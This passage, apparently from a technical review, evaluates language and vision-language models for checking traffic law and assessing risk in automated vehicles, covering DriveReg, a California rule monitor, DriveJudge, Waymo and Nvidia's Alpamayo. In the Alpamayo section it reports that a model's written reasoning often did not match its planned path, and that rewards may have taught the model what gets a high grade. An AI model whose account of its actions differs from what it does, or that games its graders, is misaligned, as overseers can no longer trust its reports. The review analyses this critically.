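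Because all tags must match, missing a single tag can also make the method miss a rule. Jian and colleagues tested it on scenes whose tags were already known. If software on the road detected each tag independently 63.1% of the time, the average for labels in the truck study, it would find a rule that needs two tags only about 40% of the time and give no warning when it missed one.

For the final duties and bans, the researchers measured how many words the output shared with a reference answer. Their method scored 0.73 out of 1 for duties and 0.77 for bans, against 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. The paper describes the gains as 36.9% and 38.2%, but these are percentage points, and the scores roughly doubled. The method is much better at retrieving and restating the law, but it is less clear how often its output was legally correct, because "do not cross the solid line" and "do not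 cross the dashed line" share five of their six words.

Without the retrieved laws, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.23 for duties and 0.15 for bans, although it did well on driving-licence exam questions. GPT-4o showed a similar contrast in the UK driving theory test.

Jian and colleagues also used their method to monitor 20 automated vehicles in a competition held on real roads with simulated traffic. Seventeen of the vehicles crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians on crossings. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. Experts confirmed the results, but the paper gives no separate count of violations that the method missed.

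### California rules as test oracles

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses the California Vehicle Code as its oracle, the criterion that decides whether a test run has passed. GPT-4o mini reads a crash report's summary and sketch, fills in a structured form with the weather, road, vehicles and traffic violation, then checks its own form against the report. Templates turn the form into a simulation in which the open-source driving system Autoware controls the ego vehicle. A separate program measures behavior such as speed, stopping, lane keeping and headway, and checks it against 11 California rules.

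This arrangement limits the language model's influence on the verdict. GPT-4o mini can set up the wrong crash or name the wrong rule, but it can't change the monitor's finding that a vehicle ran a red light. The monitor also gets exact positions from the simulator, so it avoids the misread lane lines that were a problem in DriveReg.

Safa and colleagues compared the forms for 50 crashes with versions written by people. The weather and road fields were 100% correct, the broken rules 98% and the vehicles' behaviour 97% (the abstract swaps the last two figures). The researchers attribute the remaining errors to vague legal language and unclear arrows in police sketches. They argue that agreement between annotators is essential for such a comparison, but they cite a kappa of 0.68 from an earlier project and don't publish their own.

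The monitor and two human assessors counted violations in six simulated scenarios. The monitor and one assessor each counted 13, and the other assessor counted 11. Equal totals don't prove that the monitor and the assessors found the same violations. In the scenario on a curve, all three counted two violations, but the paper lists one of them as running a red light, which is unexpected on a curve.

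The crash reports come from a national database, so the pipeline applies California law to crashes in other states too. That is reasonable for testing whether a vehicle is ready for California, but it can't establish who broke the law in the original crash. Measurements of speed and position also can't show whether a driver had an excuse. In one report, a car's brakes failed before a T-junction, and a monitor that checks only whether the car stopped will still record a violation.

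### Formal rules or a model as judge

The California monitor and DriveReg apply the law in different ways. A formal rule might prohibit moving left if the line on the left is solid and separates opposing traffic. A program applies that rule the same way every time, and a lawyer can inspect the rule. A model judge produces a judgment from the text of the law and a description of the scene, and that judgment may change with the wording of either.

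Model judges can cover much more law than formal rule checks for the same effort. DriveReg's scenarios involve 562 rules, while the California monitor tests 11. Someone has to write each formal rule with measurable conditions and revise it when the law changes. For example, a prompt can quote "keep a safe distance" as written, but a program can't check it until someone specifies the distance.

Language models can help translate traffic rules into formal logic, though not reliably enough to work alone. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that TR2MTL, a system using GPT-4, correctly translated 72.91% of traffic rules into a logic that can express timing. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had the later GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language based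 on logic. German courts had derived all 20 rules from a single road marking, the solid white line.

The researchers tried three prompts. With the original wording and 19 examples, the model got 12 rules right. With simplified English and 19 examples, it got 11. The third prompt gave no examples but told the model to identify the parts of the rule, describe the scene and only then write the code, and the model got 15 right. The third prompt's lead over the original wording could easily be chance, because their results differed on only five rules, of which the third prompt got four right and the original wording got one.

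Even the rules for a solid white line have many exceptions. Under the German rules, a driver may not cross the line to turn left, but may drive across it where it marks the edge of the carriageway. Another rule allows crossing only "in exceptional cases". Even if that phrase is translated faithfully, somebody must still define what is exceptional. Zin and colleagues also found that the generated code captured many exceptions but did not consistently establish which rule takes priority when two conflict.

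*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points out that people resolve such questions through social norms or a judge's discretion. A language model may be able to imitate some of that discretion. Sun, Xie and colleagues tested this in *DriveJudge* (2026) on 1,083 two-second clips that people had marked as reasonable or unreasonable driving. Their fixed rules are measures of driving quality, such as lane keeping and collision avoidance, rather than statutes, but they raise the same problem with exceptions.

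The table shows how often each judge would rank a randomly chosen reasonable clip above an unreasonable one (guessing would score 50%).

| Judge | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% |
| DriveJudge (a trained model chooses which fixed rules apply) | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4 classified up to 76.7% of the clips correctly, but 76.7% of the clips showed reasonable driving, so always answering "reasonable" would have done as well. The comparison is unfair to the fixed rules, because the researchers deliberately collected human driving that scored badly on them. In a fairer test of combining a model with the fixed rules, two models received the same kind of training. The one that scored clips directly reached 68.7%, while the one that chose among the rules reached 78.0%.

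In one clip, a car moves into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone. The fixed rules penalise this heavily, while DriveJudge drops the lane-keeping rule and gives the car a perfect score. A dropped rule doesn't count towards the score, so a clip that breaks only that rule scores 100%. This is sensible here, but a dangerous manoeuvre could also get a perfect score if the model hallucinated the construction zone. A safer design would let the model suspend the lane-keeping rule only if a second source, such as a roadworks database, confirmed the obstruction, and would never let it suspend the collision check.

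Different translations of a rule can share mistakes, just as models that vote can. In the German test, all three prompts failed on the same three rules, including one that forbids starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. If the failures had been independent, about one shared failure would have been expected. The overlap could be due to some rules being harder than others, but also to the same model having produced all three translations.

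Formal rules and model judges also share errors when they rely on the same description of the scene. The truck study's detector gave the wrong type for about 5% of the lines annotators had marked. If it reports a solid line as dashed, both will approve a lane change across it. A map that records lane markings could expose the mistake, although it may be out of date in a work zone, where temporary lines replace the usual ones. Scenes in which the map and the camera disagree are therefore good candidates for human review, in addition to a random sample.

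## Evidence from vehicles in use and the demands of safety standards

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, says it uses a VLM in its driving system. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the system quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. A slower part, the Driving VLM, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and its own driving data. A third part, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path.

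Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes around it may be clear, so a system that looks only for free space could drive past. The VLM can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. The onboard system has the same structure as the full one, which implies that the cars run a smaller version of the vision-language model.

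Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that VLMs give the driving system "hints" but are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. That fits the *NuRisk* and *nuReasoning* results, in which models estimated distances and times poorly from images. Waymo also has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with its long head start.

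Neither of Waymo's two accounts, from December 2025 and August 2026, gives a miss rate or false-alarm rate for the VLM. The company's crash statistics can't supply these rates because they compare the whole system with human drivers. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver would have, depending on the type of crash, over more than 170 million miles to December 2025. If the VLM overlooked half of all burning vehicles, the crash rate would hardly change, because cars rarely encounter them. Running the system on recordings of such scenes, with and without the VLM, would be much more informative.

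### Which errors Waymo's own checks could catch

A separate software layer checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If a hallucinated obstacle made the car swerve towards a real one, this layer could block the manoeuvre.

The check is less likely to help with the burning vehicle. Driving past a fire that the VLM missed, or turning around because of one it hallucinated, may be legal and free of collisions. So the check seems weakest in the kind of scene for which Waymo added the VLM.

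Waymo calls this path-checking layer independent, but it wrote in its December account that the World Decoder also produces signals for checking paths. If an object is missing from the decoder's output, it could also be missing from the check, unless the layer has other sources of information.

Another program, the Critic, searches driving records for mistakes. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic and the driving system are built on the same foundation model, so they may miss the same errors. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities, which could reveal some of those errors.

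### Nvidia's Alpamayo models

The chipmaker Nvidia offers its Alpamayo models to companies developing automated vehicles. These vision-language-action models plan a path and write out their reasoning. The first, with 10 billion parameters, came out in January 2026. IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes the models as teachers for smaller ones, "rather than running directly in-vehicle", and names Lucid, JLR and Uber among the interested companies.

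Electrek, however, reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first production car to ship with Nvidia's full driving system, including "the new Alpamayo reasoning capabilities". The US launch was planned for the first quarter of 2026. Both reports could be true if the car uses a smaller model trained from Alpamayo, but neither establishes whether the car generates written reasoning on the road. The CLA's system is classed as Level 2+, so a human driver has to supervise it.

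Nvidia says it then released the weights of the larger Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August 2026. The company offers the model for commercial use, including in robotaxis, and advertises "inspectable decisions". Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that other planning software can use both the model's path and its written reasoning. By November, Nvidia was promoting a version for onboard computers, Alpamayo 2 Edge, in *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).

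The most detailed evidence comes from Nvidia's own paper on an early version, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In a road test, a car using the model drove through complex city scenes without human intervention. The paper gives no mileage, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The model took 99 milliseconds to write its reasoning and plan a path, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 2 m. It was far faster than the language models in the earlier tests, several of which took seconds to answer.

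Nvidia's researchers also ran the model and a version trained without reasoning in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. With reasoning, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, and close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. The second drop, which the paper describes as a 25% reduction, is about one scenario in 75 and well within the published uncertainty of two to three percentage points.

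### Better planning without written reasoning

Nvidia's comparison doesn't show whether the written reasoning itself improved the driving, because the model might instead have benefited from training on the explanations. Huang, Liu and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in a planning experiment on *nuReasoning*.

Their system, nuVLA, combines a small VLM with a program that plans the next five seconds of driving. They trained every version on the same clips and recorded paths. Some versions also learned from labels for the positions and movements of objects (spatial), the right manoeuvre (decision) and the risk of other actions (counterfactual). They then tested all of these versions with text output switched off.

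The planning score runs from 0 to 100. It rewards progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded drive, but a path scores zero if it leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with another road user.

| Labels added in training | Planning score | Paths leaving the drivable area | Average distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.98 | 7.9% | 1.94 m |
| Spatial | 70.64 | 7.0% | 1.60 m |
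| Decision | 70.91 | 5.9% | 1.68 m |
| All three | 73.09 | 3.8% | 1.56 m |

The gain is unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs. Over three runs, the average score was 64.52 without the labels and 72.86 with all of them. However, the other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react.

The researchers also trained a version that wrote down its action and reasons before planning. It scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for a version trained on the same kind of labels that planned without writing. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the writing had no clear effect on planning. It did raise the time per decision from 0.20 to 1.71 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 34 m.

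In the silent version, the planner uses the VLM's internal processing of the images and instructions, before the model writes any text. If an engineer asked the system to explain its path, the explanation could be accurate without having influenced that path.

The study also includes an outside test of Alpamayo-1.5, which scored poorly, at 50.45. The score is weak evidence about the model's risk assessments because Alpamayo, unlike the other planners, had no training on these clips, and half the points for a safe path depend on similarity to the recorded drive.

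### Does Alpamayo do what it writes?

Alpamayo-R1 generates its reasoning first, and its planner receives that text together with the images. The text can influence the path, but the design doesn't guarantee that the path will follow it. Waymo's system may also combine text with other information, since a diagram in Tsui's slides lists both "rationales & text tokens" and the VLM's internal data beside the decoder.

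Nvidia's researchers tested whether Alpamayo's reasoning and path agreed in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and plans a path.
2. A program converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left".
3. The program extracts the intended behaviour from the text.
4. Fixed rules compare the two. The answer scores 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either differs or the program can't identify the intention.

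They used this score and a grade for the reasoning to measure the effect of different rewards in the last stage of training. Another AI model assigned the grade by comparing the reasoning with a reference explanation. The experiment used a version with 0.5 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the much larger models Nvidia has released.

| Rewards in the last stage | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Reasoning matched path | Close encounters |
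|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, matching and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded the model only for its reasoning, the reasoning's grade rose sharply, but the path matched the reasoning less often. Rewarding agreement between the two fixed much of this problem. However, the same kinds of grading produced both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what gets a high grade.

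Higher agreement didn't reliably mean safer driving. The version with the lowest agreement had slightly fewer close encounters than the one with the highest. Close encounters fell most when the researchers also penalised unsafe paths directly.

### Why a correct explanation is weak evidence

Suppose a model encounters a pedestrian crossing the road in 1,000 scenes and, in 950 of them, correctly writes that it must yield. If its path matches its text 83% of the time, the path won't match in about 160 of those 950 scenes. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, such as steering slightly within the lane. In others, the car might keep going while its log records that it is yielding.

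A mismatch between what the model writes and the path it plans can also leave the car stuck. In one of Nvidia's examples, the model correctly wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but before the last stage of training, its planned path stopped halfway and never continued.

Even perfect agreement between a model's written assessment and its driving wouldn't prove that the assessment was right. A model that overlooks a cyclist, writes that the road is clear and maintains its speed would still pass, as it would in the truck study's consistency check.

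Engineers could test whether the text controls the planned path by keeping the images the same and changing the text, for example from "pedestrian crossing, stop" to "road clear, continue". If the path changes, a hallucinated hazard in the text could make the car brake. If it doesn't, reading the text is a poor way to check what the car will do.

### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 26262 mainly addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images. Another international standard, ISO 21448, addresses hazards that arise when the system works as intended but doesn't perform well enough. Carvalho and colleagues cite ISO 21448 as a reason for comparing models, and list perception limits, ambiguity and foreseeable misuse among the issues it covers.

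Most of the errors in risk assessments belong under ISO 21448. The table applies the distinction to some invented cases.

| Event | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A memory fault deletes a cyclist from the scene data | ISO 26262 |
| The VLM overlooks a cyclist half hidden by a van | ISO 21448 |
| The VLM hallucinates a pedestrian, and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry | ISO 21448 |
| A failing processor delivers the assessment too late | ISO 26262 |
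| The model routinely writes so much that its assessment arrives too late | ISO 21448 |
| A driver stops watching the road because the explanations sound convincing | ISO 21448 |

Running the same model on two computers protects against one computer failing, but not against an error that both copies of the model share. A different sensor might catch that error.

Developers also need to know how often the errors occur in the conditions where people will use the system, because a rate that looks tolerable in a study can be unacceptable on the road. At the trucking model's false-alarm rate of 27.7% per ten-second segment, a driver would hear about 100 false warnings in an hour of safe driving.

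Misses are harder to measure because dangerous scenes are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a VLM misses fewer than 1% of burning vehicles, a company would need about 300 encounters without a miss. If its cars met one burning vehicle every million miles, collecting those encounters would take about 300 million miles. Simulation could provide the encounters much sooner, but the measured miss rate would then depend on how closely the simulated fires resembled real ones.
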